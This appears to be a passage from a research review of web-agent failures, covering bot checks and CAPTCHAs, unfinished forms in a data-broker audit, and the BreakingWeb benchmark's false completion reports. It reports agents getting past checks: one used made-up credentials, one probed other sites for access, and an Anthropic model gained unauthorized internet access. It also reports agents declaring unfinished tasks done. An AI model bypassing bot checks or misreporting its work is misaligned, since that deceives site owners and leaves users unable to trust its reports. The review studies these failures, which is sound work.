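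That count has no denominator, so it doesn't show how often a blocked agent found another source. The browser agent also had only five steps for each piece of work, so two or three useless clicks left it few steps to recover.

Pei and colleagues fault these agents for staying on the blocked site, whereas ClawBench would have failed them for leaving it. Both judgments suit their tasks. A research question can usually be answered from more than one site, and the user rarely cares which, but a rental application on Zillow has to go through Zillow. Before leaving a blocked site, an agent should check whether the user asked for a fact or for an action on that site.

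Pei and colleagues propose a remedy in which a language model turns an agent's mistakes into written guidelines and adds them to the agent's prompt during the task. The full system raised the success rate on GAIA, one of the two question sets, from 32.7% to 57.0%. That gain covers every kind of error, and 10.9 points of it came from running two versions of the agent in parallel and counting a task as successful if either version succeeded.

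In June 2026, Fayolle and colleagues reported a wider range of reactions. They set up ten small websites, nine with at least one kind of bot check, and sent six agents to write a post on each. Because they ran the servers, they could see whether a post had actually arrived.

Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, refused to solve one type of CAPTCHA in 20 attempts. It made 124 visits in total, and only two of the ten sites used that CAPTCHA, so it probably refused in a large share of its encounters. The main results nevertheless list the extension as passing the same check when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two results are compatible because the researchers gave an agent a second, more permissive prompt if the first one failed, and listed a pass if either worked. Users may therefore see the extension refuse a challenge on one attempt and complete it on another.

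Other agents kept going without solving the challenge. Skyvern, a commercial agent, sometimes reloaded the page in what looked like an endless loop. It also tried to open an account with the CAPTCHA's supplier using made-up credentials. ChatGPT Agent, stuck at the background check, went to the researchers' other test sites and clicked buttons there, apparently to gain access. Fayolle and colleagues don't report how often these behaviors occurred, so they may be rare, but an agent that opens accounts under false details can do more damage than one that fails.

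Agents with advertised "stealth" features did not do consistently better, and some checks blocked them more often than the ordinary versions.

### Should an agent try to get through?

*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) describes expecting agents to bypass CAPTCHAs on their own as "both unrealistic and ethically problematic". The paper doesn't explain the ethical objection, but an obvious one is that the agent would be deceiving the site on the user's behalf. A CAPTCHA is meant to check that the visitor is a person, so an agent that passes it falsely presents itself as human.

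Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models similarly requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Under such a rule, GLM-5 should have stopped at Zillow once it understood what the check was for. The first attempt is harder to classify, because an agent that presses the button as the page asks is in one sense following the site's instructions and in another claiming to be human.

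ClawBench's scoring rules require an agent to attempt a CAPTCHA, and Zhang and colleagues argue that progress depends partly on agents interacting with pages more like people do. But they say in their ethics statement that the benchmark is not intended for bypassing bot checks or websites' terms of service.

The argument for letting agents in is that a person who may book a ticket on a site can reasonably want a program to do it for them, much as they might ask an assistant. Meta, whose Muse agent several sites have blocked, argues that a site that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer behind it. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, describes Meta's position and summarizes The Verge's reporting on the blocks.

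Some blocks also seem to be accidental. In *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, Parvez (2026) distinguishes sites that block agents for security or as a deliberate choice from sites that mistake them for scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk. According to ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch report, Amazon blocked Muse on purpose, but agents also triggered human-verification prompts at Walmart, a partner.

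Websites block agents for both commercial and security reasons. According to Neely, JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab block agents from customer accounts, citing security, while Delta stops them from booking tickets and Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data. A business may not want another company's software between it and its customers. The security concern is real, since the tools that book one seat for a customer can also buy hundreds for resale or try stolen passwords on many accounts. CAPTCHAs can also stop an agent that is acting without anyone's permission. Capelouto (2026) reports in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* that a CAPTCHA stumped an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorized internet access during testing and was trying to register an account on a software site.

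The user's permission covers less than Meta's argument suggests. It applies to the user's own account and money, but the site still decides who may use its pages and how. An agent that meets a check usually can't tell whether the site has excluded agents deliberately or has mistaken it for a scraper, so the better default is to stop, say which site blocked the task, and let the user decide what to do. Stopping loses the user a few minutes, while bypassing the check could break the site's terms on the user's behalf and perhaps lose them their account.

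### Signed agents

A site that wants to admit some agents needs a reliable way to recognize them. Browsers and bots already send a name with each request, but any program can copy someone else's. A digital signature is much harder to fake, and it works as follows:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of matching keys. It publishes one and keeps the other secret.
2. For each request, the harness uses the secret key to compute a signature over details such as the site's address and the time.
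3. The site checks the signature with the published key. A match shows that the request came from someone who holds the secret key.
4. The site then applies its own policy. It may admit the agent, limit it to certain pages, charge it or turn it away.

The signature covers the address and the time, so nobody can usefully copy it to another site or reuse it much later. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, defines a way to sign web requests like this. The language model plays no part in signing, so a ReAct agent can use signatures without changing how it reasons.

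Signatures would help most when a site blocks an agent by accident. If Walmart wants Muse to visit, it can recognize Muse's signature and skip the human-verification prompt. Signatures don't help when a site blocks an agent deliberately, and they make that block easier to enforce. A signature also identifies the company that runs the agent but doesn't prove that a particular user approved a particular purchase. Someone who runs an open-source agent on their own computer may have no well-known company to vouch for it.

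Adoption still looked limited in the fall of 2026. ClawBeat reported in October that Meta, Walmart, Stripe and others had begun developing an open standard for communication between agents and businesses. 24matins' *Les protections anti-bot deviennent le nouveau mur des agents IA* (2026) says the standard is meant to let authorized agents interact with websites. Neither account specifies whether it will rely on signatures. If one of the partners' own sites was still blocking agents by accident, then a reliable way to let permitted agents through was not yet in general use.

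Disguising agents as human visitors is unlikely to work for long. Fayolle and colleagues tested six agents, and a few got past every check. But the researchers could still tell all six apart from human visitors, and from one another, by combining technical details of the agents' connections and browsers. A site may therefore be able to block agents that don't identify themselves.

### How blocked tasks change benchmark scores

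Researchers who test agents on live sites have to decide how to score blocked tasks. Suppose an agent completes *s* tasks out of *n*, and bot checks stop it on *b* of the others. Its score is *s*/*n* if blocked tasks count as failures and *s*/(*n* − *b*) if the researchers exclude them.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ClawBench, *s* is 51 and *n* is 153, which gives the published score of 33.3%. Bot checks accounted for 8 of the 26 sampled failures. If they accounted for the same share of all 102 failures, *b* would be about 31 and the score without blocked tasks would be about 42%. This is only an illustration because the sample is so small. Even if the researchers had picked the 26 runs at random, the adjusted score could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 50%.

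The way researchers score blocked tasks also affects how agents compare. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, 20 are behind bot checks, and two agents each complete 40 of the 80 open tasks. The first agent stops at every check, while the second gets past some and completes five more tasks. If blocked tasks count as failures, the second agent wins by 45% to 40%, but on the open tasks alone they tie at 50%. Counting blocked tasks as failures, which is the usual method, therefore rewards developers for building agents that get past checks, whether or not the researchers intend it.

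ClawBench passes an agent that does everything correctly up to a phone-verification step, even though it can't finish the task, but fails one that does everything correctly up to a CAPTCHA it can't solve. Both steps require something the agent doesn't have, so a consistent rule would treat them alike.

Leaving out blocked tasks is also risky, because someone has to decide which tasks qualify. Akkil and colleagues reviewed 11 published results on WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on live sites. Three counted CAPTCHAs as failures, and the other eight came with no explanation of how CAPTCHAs were handled. Browser-use's developers reported 89% after removing 55 tasks as "impossible", many of which Akkil and colleagues considered merely difficult. If those 55 tasks had counted as failures, the score would have been about 81%.

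In their version of the benchmark, Akkil and colleagues let a person solve a CAPTCHA if the task depends on the site that shows it. An agent can retry after an outside problem, such as a CAPTCHA or an outage, but not after its own mistake, and it fails if it completes the task on a different site. Under these rules, OpenAI's Operator completed 68.6% of the 535 tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI reported on the original benchmark. CAPTCHAs alone can't explain the gap, because many of the tasks were also different. Several of the researchers work for Emergence AI, which makes a competing agent.

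A score with human help measures how well an agent navigates once it is inside a site. Someone who plans to leave an agent unattended needs the lower score, which counts blocked tasks as failures. Publishing both scores, along with the number of blocked tasks, would serve either reader. Recording what the agent did when blocked would also help, because both scores give the same zero to an agent that stops and explains the problem and one that spends half an hour reloading the page.

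## Forms misread or left unfinished: an audit of 456 data-broker sites

An agent can also fail on a page that has no bot check and nothing covering the controls. This often happens with forms, because the agent has to match many facts to many fields, and one wrong or missing entry can make the submission useless.

### What makes a form hard

People identify a form field by reading the words next to it, but the DOM associates those words with the field only if the developer linked them. Without that link, a text-based harness may list the field as "textbox" with no name, and the model has to guess its purpose from the surrounding text. *Finetuning LLMs for Automatic Form Interaction on Web-Browser in Selenium Testing Framework* (2025) reports that models writing test scripts for forms most often failed by choosing the wrong element. They picked hidden copies of a field, the wrong option in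 a group, or a field with a similar name elsewhere on the page, such as the search box in the header.

A clearly attached label can still be ambiguous. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) gives the example "When did you start?", which could refer to an activity, a job or high school. It also describes fields that depend on earlier answers. If a student says they are not a US citizen, a visa field may replace the Social Security number field. An agent that plans all its entries from the first snapshot won't have an answer ready for the visa field.

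Longer forms often have several pages, and later pages may load only after the visitor presses "Next". Until then, their fields may not be in the DOM, so neither an element list nor a screenshot can show them.

Some text boxes accept only values from a list. Typing "Chicago" brings up suggestions, and the site records nothing until the visitor selects one. If an agent types the name and moves on, the text stays visible but the site treats the field as empty. The harness in *WebChallenger* (2026) compares the form before and after opening such a list, then prompts the model to choose among the new elements.

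Finally, most forms validate (check) the visitor's entries, either as the visitor leaves each field or on submission. The error message may appear beside a field that has scrolled out of view. The submit button may stay disabled until validation finishes, so an early click does nothing.

Choosing the value seems to be the easier part. Of the ComponentBench failures that Guan and colleagues sorted automatically, only 3.6% came from a wrong value, while 11.6% came from omitting a final confirmation such as "Apply" or "OK". But the benchmark's instructions usually state the value, whereas in a real application the agent may have to find it in a résumé or work it out.

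### Date pickers

A date picker can combine several of these problems. The calendar may open in a pop-up, show one month at a time, ignore typed text and need a final click on "Done". *UI-CUBE* (2025), a benchmark for agents that use business software, has 20 date-picker tasks. They differ in several ways, including whether the visitor selects one day or a range, whether the visitor clicks or types, and which dates the site's rules exclude.

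Date pickers were already an obstacle for early web agents. In *WILBUR*, Lutz, Bohra and colleagues (2024) tested a text-only GPT-4 Turbo agent on WebVoyager's live sites and found that it got stuck in the date selectors on Google Flights and Booking.com. The basic agent completed 2.4% of the Flights tasks and 4.5% of the Booking tasks. The scores were no better, at 0% and 2.3%, when the agent could return to an earlier page after a mistake. The full system, which also learned from successful and failed runs, reached 38.6% on Booking. This suggests that knowing how the site worked helped the agent more than another attempt did, although the scores cover every kind of failure, not just those in date selectors.

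Newer models do better. The six models that Guan and colleagues tested in several harnesses averaged 71.2% on date and time controls. They averaged 59.4% with only a screenshot and 83.4% in browser-use. *FineState-Bench* (2026) reports near-zero success rates for setting dates, times and dropdowns exactly, but it scores a single click, and many calendars need several.

A recent model can still fail on unusual calendars. On the scheduling site Doodle, Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-5.4 try about a dozen ways to bypass the weekly grid with scripts before giving up. Another run succeeded by clicking each date and typing the time.

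### The audit

The most detailed evidence on unfinished forms comes from a study of data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets Californians request a copy of the data a company holds about them. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) tested whether an agent could find designs that mislead or obstruct people making such a request. The study covered 456 working websites from California's official registry of data brokers.

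The agent used GPT-5 in browser-use, followed the ReAct cycle, and read both the DOM and screenshots. On each site, it had to find the privacy policy, list every way to request data and open any web form. It then had to select "United States", "California", "Consumer" and the option for accessing data, waiting five seconds after each choice for new fields to appear, and record every field and whether it was required. A person had already followed the same procedure on 100 randomly chosen sites and recorded the screen.

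Neither the person nor the agent submitted any requests, so a complete run means the agent saw the whole process up to submission. The study cannot show how the agent would have handled error messages after pressing "Submit".

Browser-use sets a success flag when the agent finishes its planned steps. In early trials, Sun and colleagues noticed that the flag could indicate success for a run that had stopped partway through a form, so they added a verification step:

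| Sites | Complete according to browser-use | Complete after verification |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 95% | 87% |
| Other 356 | 89% | 79% |

By these rates, about 88 sites failed verification. If those include every site that browser-use marked as failed, it wrongly marked about half of them as complete.

To build the verification step, the researchers read the agent's own descriptions of its problems and grouped them into six categories. From then on, the agent had to report whether anything had blocked it, choose one category and give evidence. A run with such a report counted as a failure whatever the flag indicated. The categories made up these shares of the incomplete runs:

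| Category | Share | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Automation instability | 26.7% | The browser crashed or timed out |
| Security barriers | 25.8% | A CAPTCHA or bot check blocked the agent |
| Interaction failure | 24.4% | The agent found the form but did not reveal all its fields |
| Navigation failure | 10.1% | The agent could not find the request process |
| Content format limitations | 7.8% | The instructions were in a PDF the agent could not read |
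| Agent instability | 5.1% | The agent's output was malformed or its plan incomplete |

The six percentages have no stated total, and they don't match the 88 failed sites. The rounded completion rates allow for 86 to 89 failures, but no total in that range produces these percentages. The smallest total that does is 217, made up of 58, 56, 53, 22, 17 and 11 cases. The percentages may therefore include runs with all four prompts that the researchers tried on the first 100 sites, or count more than one problem per run. Multiplying 24.4% by 88 would not give a reliable count of sites with unfinished forms. The three largest categories are also too close to rank with confidence. If the total is 217, the first has only five more cases than the third.

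### The "Next" button that nobody pressed

Suppose a broker's form has two pages. The first has fields for a name, an email address, a state and the type of request. The second requires the user to upload a government ID. The agent selects "California" and "Access my data", waits five seconds and sees no new fields. It records four fields, writes that the form is short and clear, and finishes without pressing "Next". Browser-use marks the run as a success. The audit then records a simple four-field form and misses the excessive ID requirement, which is the kind of obstacle it was meant to find.

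Sun and colleagues describe agents stopping in this way, but their verification catches only some cases. An agent can report an interaction failure if it presses "Next" and gets no response, but if it mistakes the first page for the whole form, it sees no failure to report and its run still counts as complete. The verified rates of 87% and 79% are therefore probably too high. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' self-reports may contain errors, though they found few in their early trials.

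The screen recordings could have provided a stronger check. Comparing the agent's list of fields with the form in each recording would have revealed missing pages on the first 100 sites, including any the agent had not noticed. The researchers instead used the recordings to grade the agent's judgments about misleading designs.

Those grades suggest that even complete runs missed parts of some sites. Even excluding runs that failed verification, the agent identified only 40.5% of the cases of hidden information that people had found. The information was often in sections that visitors had to expand, or behind links that looked like ordinary text. In some of the missed cases, the agent may have seen the information but misjudged it.

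### Exploring branches and saving progress

Sun and colleagues propose that agents explore the different versions of a form instead of following a single path. They also suggest saving checkpoints so that an agent can resume after a crash. They tested neither idea. They did compare four prompts, but chose between them by how well the agent judged the designs, not by how many forms it completed.

Exploring every branch of a form could become expensive, because *m* menus of *k* options each have *k*ᵐ combinations. Three menus with four options each have 64, and at the audit's cost of about $0.52 per site, 64 full runs would cost about $33. Changing one menu at a time takes only 1 + *m*(*k* − 1) runs, or 10 in this example, but misses any field that depends on two answers together. An auditor may need all these branches, but someone filing their own request only needs to complete every page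 of the branch that matches their answers.

Checkpoints should help with crashes, but a web address alone often can't restore a half-finished form. The WILBUR agent went back by reloading an earlier address, and Lutz and colleagues note that this reset the page. To restore a form, an agent would also have to save the answers and enter them again. Even then, it couldn't undo anything the site's server had already recorded.

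A final inspection takes less work than either idea. After the model fills in a form, the *WebChallenger* harness looks for required fields that are still empty and fields the page has marked as invalid, then sends the model back to them. The model can then take up to 15 more actions before it submits or leaves the form. This should catch a forgotten postal code, but it can't find empty fields on a page that hasn't loaded. To catch those, a harness could also keep the run going while the page has an unused "Next" button.

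When a form requires an answer the user hasn't given, the agent can't get it by looking at the form again. In an example from *Fara-1.5* (2026), a user authorizes an agent to submit a feedback form but doesn't answer one required question. The agent asks the user for the answer, enters it word for word and submits the form without asking for permission again.

Another approach is to write down the expected result of every step, as software testers do. Chevrot, Vernotte and colleagues (2025), in *Are Autonomous Web Agents Good Testers?*, gave agents 113 test cases for three web applications. In one case, the agent logs in, writes a comment under a camera listing and presses "Send". It should then see a green notice of approval and, in the next step, the comment itself. A test case passes only if every step works and every result matches the one written down.

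Chevrot and colleagues' better agent, PinATA, gave the correct verdict in about 60% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The researchers point to the agents' tendency to misread both the actions and the expected results. An agent with a checklist can still misjudge whether it has completed an item. For the two-page form, a fixed rule in the harness, such as requiring a particular heading from page two, would be more dependable.

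### Right values in the wrong fields

An agent can reach every page and still put the wrong information in a field. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FormFactory*, tested this with 1,250 sets of source material, such as résumés and written descriptions, and 25 forms to fill in from them. The models saw a screenshot and had to give the coordinates of every click. The scores for whole forms were:

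| Model | Correct clicks | Correct values |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max | 1.1% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 70.7% |
| Grok 3 | 0.0% | 70.7% |
| Doubao-vision-pro-32k | 0.0% | 64.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 11.3% |

GPT-4o scored low on values partly because it often refused the task. Li and colleagues counted a value as correct if it appeared anywhere in the model's output, so the value scores don't measure how many fields a model completed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, produced the right date for 99.7% of date fields but never clicked the right place to enter one.

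The click scores are weak evidence about agents that use the ReAct cycle, because the FormFactory models wrote all the actions for a page at once and couldn't notice that the first click had missed and adjust the second. Newer models are also much better at aiming clicks from a screenshot. Gemini 3 Flash completed 85.4% of the ComponentBench tasks working from screenshots, though those tasks are much shorter than a whole form.

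In *FormGym*, Toles, Song and colleagues (2025) tested agents on printable forms, which the agents receive as images without a DOM. Claude 4 filled in 4.5% of the fields correctly. This rose to 23.0% with FieldFinder, a small model that locates a named field on the page. Claude Computer Use, which worked in an online image editor with a limit of five minutes per page, got 21.1%.

The most common FieldFinder errors were placing text just outside the right field and placing it in another field with a similar name. On the car-loan forms, which have 88.6 fields on average, a misplaced entry easily causes two errors, because it leaves one field empty and spoils another. A web agent that selects fields by element number avoids some of these errors, but it can still confuse two fields with similar names, such as the applicant's address and the co-applicant's.

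A wrong entry is usually worse than a blank one, because the site may accept it without showing an error. A single accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two. *CRAFT* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 327 spreadsheet forms and, for 200 of them, reports both precision (the share of the agent's entries that are correct) and recall (the share of the expected entries that the agent got right). Someone deciding whether to check every field before submission mainly needs to know the precision.

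### Replacing clicks with typed actions

Some researchers would rather spare agents the form altogether. Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that websites should offer typed actions, which they call web verbs. A typed action is a function with named inputs, a structured result and documented behavior. For the data request, it might look like this:

```
requestMyData(name: text, email: text, state: US state)
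    returns: request number, or an error
```

The agent supplies the three values and gets back either a request number or an error it can act on. It never has to find a field, operate a menu or press "Next".

The function can call the website's server directly or run a prepared script that clicks through the existing pages. The script still depends on the page's design, but a developer can write and test it once for every agent to use. Typed actions would also supply the commands that Piet and colleagues need for their fixed programs.

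Jiang and colleagues built such functions for more than ten websites and report that all of their more than 100 test tasks succeeded. They describe only two comparisons with a browser-use agent. In one, the task was to rank hotels in Anchorage by their total distance from several museums. The program built from typed actions added up the separate distances, while the browser agent measured one route through all the museums. Both comparisons involve searching and calculating, so they are weak evidence about long forms. The researchers also wrote the functions themselves, which may have made the tasks easier to cover.

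Much of the work would fall to site owners, who would have to maintain a second interface alongside their pages, keep its names stable when they redesign the site, and specify what each action requires and permits. Some owners also depend on people visiting their pages, for example to see advertising or give consent. Jiang and colleagues respond that outside developers could write the first functions, much as they write browser extensions, and that an action can pause for the user's confirmation. This would save site owners work at first, but a redesign could break the outside developers' functions without warning.

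Many data brokers would have little reason to help agents. Sun and colleagues' agent reported unnecessary obstacles, such as excessive ID requirements, in 48.6% of the runs that passed verification on the 356 sites. A company that puts such obstacles in people's way is unlikely to remove them for agents unless the law requires it.

A less ambitious option is to keep the form and repair its structure. In *Affora*, Gao (2026) built 60 kinds of controls in plain HTML and in eight popular component libraries. A mid-tier model succeeded 91% of the time with plain HTML and between 68.3% and 86.7% with the libraries. In a separate repair test, correcting the controls' markup raised success from 43% to 67%, and exposing their choices and current state as well raised it to 90%. Gao also found that splitting a form into steps made agents do more work without a demonstrated gain in completion.

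These repairs also depend on the site owner, and the evidence for them comes from the designer of the system that recommends them. But they don't require a second interface, and they overlap with the work of making a site usable with a screen reader.

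## Reporting a task as done when it is not: the BreakingWeb experiment

An agent can fill in every field correctly, press the right button and still produce a false completion, because the website may never record the change. In the data-broker audit, browser-use marked some half-finished forms as successes, but the agents submitted nothing, so nobody could compare their reports with what a server had stored. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* presents BreakingWeb, a benchmark that allows this comparison in every run because its developers host the websites themselves.

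The benchmark dates from September 2026 and has 519 tasks across seven websites modeled on Gmail, Amazon, Reddit, Booking, the stock-trading service Robinhood, a patient portal and a course-management system. An agent attempts each task once on the ordinary site and once on a version with a deliberate change. The instruction and the conditions for success stay the same, so the difference between the two pass rates is the effect of the change.

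### Scoring by what the server recorded

After each run, the evaluator compares the server's data with a snapshot from before the run. Every task specifies changes the agent must make and data it must leave alone. Let *ρₚ* be the share of required change *p* that the agent achieved, *wₚ* the weight of that change, and *λₙ* the penalty for disturbing protected item *n*. Then

score = Σ *wₚρₚ* / Σ *wₚ* − Σ *λₙ*

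with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. One Gmail task is to mark all five unread invoice emails as read. An agent that marks four of them scores 0.8 and fails. An agent that marks all five plus an unrelated message incurs a penalty and also fails. Only a score of 1 with no penalty is a pass, and the agent's own account of the run has no effect on it.

### Four layers and seven behaviors

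BreakingWeb changes a site at one or more of four layers. At the seed layer, it adds content before the page loads, such as a phishing email or a near copy of a product. At the server layer, it alters the stored data, for instance by scrambling timestamps. At the network layer, it intercepts requests between the browser and the server, and can delay them, return an error or send back a false success. At the client layer, it changes the page inside the browser, for example with a button that ignores clicks. About 40% of the tasks combine changes at two or three layers.

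A competent user has to be able to notice each change and work around it. The researchers also labeled each one with the behavior that recovery mainly requires. The last column shows how far the pass rate fell, averaged over the six agents that read page text:

| Behavior | Example of a change | Average drop, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding (finding the right target) | Several near-identical products | 26 |
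| Planning | A missing prerequisite | 16 |
| State tracking | A list in shuffled order | 14 |
| Backtracking | A planted wrong answer that leads to a dead end | 33 |
| Patience | Slow responses | 10 |
| Exploration | A hidden button | 7 |
| Verification | A "Saved" message when nothing was saved | 33 |

### The results

The six agents used the browser-use library and could take up to 40 actions per run. All six lost ground on the changed sites:

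| Model | Ordinary site | Changed site | Drop, in points | Failed, of changed runs declared finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 27.6 | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 20.6 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 26.2 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 22.9 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 22.2 | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 17.9 | 85% |

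The average drop was 22.9 points. On the changed site, agents failed about half of the tasks they had solved on the ordinary one.

The last column matters most to someone who has only an agent's report to go on. The Gemini and GPT agents ended at least 99% of their changed runs by declaring them finished, although the harness also had an action for reporting a task as impossible. The two Claude models declared only about 65% of their runs finished, but when they did, they were wrong about as often as the Gemini models.

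These percentages apply to sites built to cause trouble. On the ordinary sites, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 28% of its runs, so its completion reports were probably right much more often there. The column also counts runs in which the agent made every required change but altered something it should have left alone. These made up about a quarter of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures. Without them, roughly 40% of the runs it declared finished on the changed sites were missing a required change.

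### The product return

One task asks the agent to return an item on the imitation Amazon. On the ordinary site Gemini 3.1 Pro passed. On the changed site, the run went as follows:

1. The agent submitted the return, and the browser sent the request toward the server.
2. The network layer intercepted the request and never passed it on.
3. It sent the browser a forged reply with code 200, the web's standard signal that a request succeeded.
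4. The page treated the return as accepted, while the server still had no record of one.
5. The agent declared the run finished at step five, without opening the order.

The agent had 35 actions left and could have exposed the error with one or two of them. The confirmation on the page came from the reply to the agent's own request, so it could be no more accurate than that reply. Reopening the order would have sent a separate request for the stored data, which would have shown no return. The agent could then have resubmitted the return, because these interceptions stop after a set number of requests.

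A re-read only works if it fetches new data from the server. Looking at the confirmation a second time, or scrolling up on the same page, would have given the agent the same false information.

The agent treated the observation after its last action as proof of the result. That is usually reasonable, since most sites show a confirmation only after a save has worked. The harness's prompt instructed every agent to verify that the task was complete before ending the run, but this general instruction was evidently not enough, perhaps because models treat a success message as verification.

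False success responses were the main change in 504 of the six agents' 3,114 changed runs, and 70% of those 504 failed. The failure rate ranged by model from 62% to 94%, with GPT-5.4 mini the highest. In a smaller test with three agents, pass rates fell with each increase in the number of requests the site falsely confirmed, from zero to three.

### When the agent notices one problem and misses the next

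A Robinhood run shows that an agent can recover from a visible error and still miss a hidden one. The task was to sell all shares of the worst-performing stock and spend the proceeds on the best performer. When Gemini 3.1 Pro placed its first order, the site returned an error. The agent switched to the advanced trading page and later tried a different type of order. The site then returned a forged success response with the status "pending". At step 22 the agent reported that it had placed both orders, but none of the eight required checks passed.

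The word "pending" on the page should have prompted the agent to check the account. But as BreakingWeb describes this task, every later attempt to trade also received a forged reply, which would break the experiment's own rule that a careful user can recover. An agent that checked could then only have reported the problem, and the scoring gives no credit for an honest report.

The researchers label both this task and the product return as tests of backtracking, but in both runs the agent skipped verification. This seems to be common, since 253 of the 289 classified failures on backtracking tasks (88%) were false completions. The two largest drops in the table of behaviors may therefore come mostly from the same weakness.

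Slow pages and temporary errors caused much less trouble, lowering scores on patience tasks by an average of 10 points. A plausible reason is that a delay or an error message shows the agent that something is wrong, while a forged confirmation gives it a reason to stop. But the average is based on only about 25 tasks per agent, and the results varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost nothing on these tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 24 points, or six tasks.

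The low figure for exploration is also misleading. Agents did poorly on those tasks even on the ordinary sites, so their success rate had less room to fall. Once the sites changed, they failed a third of the exploration tasks they had solved before.

### What counts as a false completion

The researchers sorted failed runs with fixed rules. They called a run a "belief failure" if the agent ended it with its completion action while a required change was missing. These false completions made up 75% of the six agents' classified failures. In another 18%, the agent made the required changes but also altered protected data. The remaining 7% ended without a completion action, mostly with the agent repeating itself.

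The rules do not take into account what the final message means. An agent that used the completion action to write "the site would not accept the return" would still be counted as having a false belief. A keyword search splits the category further by looking for words such as "submitted" or "saved" in the agent's last thought, but it would also find "submitted" in "could not be submitted". The researchers accept that the split is fragile and rely on the combined total, but that total can also include honest reports, and they don't say how many.

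The category also includes runs in which the agent completed an action on the wrong target. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 had to order the best-value five-star kitchen product in a price range. The site listed several nearly identical products, and the agent bought the wrong one. The server recorded the order, so checking that it existed would not have revealed the mistake. The agent needed to compare the product with the instruction. Of the 1,380 false completions, 515 came from tasks that mainly test whether an agent can pick the right target. Some of those tasks also include false confirmations, so it is unclear how many of the 515 were caused by wrong choices.

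The rules left 432 failures without a label. Among the six text-reading agents, only Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had unlabeled failures, 250 in total. Counting them lowers the share of false completions from 75% to 66% overall, from 62% to about 43% for Opus 4.7, and from 79% to about 49% for Sonnet 4.6. Many of these runs probably hit the 20-minute time limit, since the two Claude models were the slowest of the six and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 13 minutes per run.

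False completion is still the most common failure, but for the two Claude models it accounts for about half of failures or slightly less.

### How artificial are the changes?

The researchers chose how often each kind of problem occurs, and as many as 210 of the 519 tasks may contain a false confirmation, either as the main change or as an extra. A benchmark built this way will produce many false completions whatever the agents' usual habits. Real sites sometimes confirm a change that they then fail to save, but nobody knows how often, though it surely happens in far fewer than 40% of tasks.

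False confirmations also account for much of the drop in pass rates. Pass rates fell by 51.5 points on tasks whose only change was a silent failure to save, and by 4.8 points on tasks whose only change was a set of similar-looking items. The researchers did not assign these changes to tasks at random, so the tasks may differ in other ways. False confirmations don't explain the entire drop, though. Each of the six agents still lost between 10 and 19 points with the three most common types of change removed.

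The answer key for some tasks is also questionable. One task asks the agent to add the cheapest item in the Electronics category to the cart, but the changed site has four charging cables tied at $7.99. Any of them would satisfy the user, but the evaluator accepts only the original, so the benchmark records a failure if the agent adds another one and reports success. This problem probably doesn't explain much of the result, since the drop is small when similar-looking items are the only change.

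The 40-action limit can't explain the main finding, because fewer than 1% of runs reached it. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 up to 60 actions and more time on 36 failed runs that had reached the limit, 28 failed again. Two open models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B, also did worse on the changed sites, by 14.3 and 12.1 points.

### Agents that see only screenshots

Three of the models also attempted the tasks from screenshots alone and did much worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28.1% of tasks on the ordinary sites and 13.1% on the changed ones. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 33.7% to 15.8%, and GPT-5.4 from 10.2% to 5.6%.

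They also failed differently, with false completions making up only 42% of their classified failures. Another 57% were failures to act, and in nearly all of these, the agent repeated the same action at least five times in a row. An agent that can't get a menu to open never gets far enough to wrongly report success. GPT-5.4 was an exception, as 66% of its failures were false completions. When it declared a changed run finished, it was wrong 94% of the time.

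This can't be attributed to vision alone, because the screenshot agents also ran in a different harness, BrowserGym, which did not show them the error message from their last action. The text-reading agents got that message at every step. An agent that clicks a dead button and sees an unchanged screenshot has less reason to try something else than one that also reads "element doesn't exist". Giving both groups the same error messages would show how much of the repetition comes from the missing feedback.

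### How people did

Four research collaborators attempted 140 of the tasks. They passed 76.4% on the ordinary sites and 66.4% on the changed ones, a drop of 10.0 points. When each person repeated the same task immediately after a reset, the rates were 80.7% and 75.0%, a drop of 5.7 points. The changes mostly made people take longer and click more. On first attempts, the median time rose from 76 to 82 seconds.

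The agents got only one attempt at each task, so it is fairer to compare them with the humans' first attempts. On that comparison, the agents' average drop was a little more than twice the human drop. This ratio is approximate because the agents' figure covers all 519 tasks. On a balanced sample of 140 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each lost about 27 points, somewhat more than on the full set.

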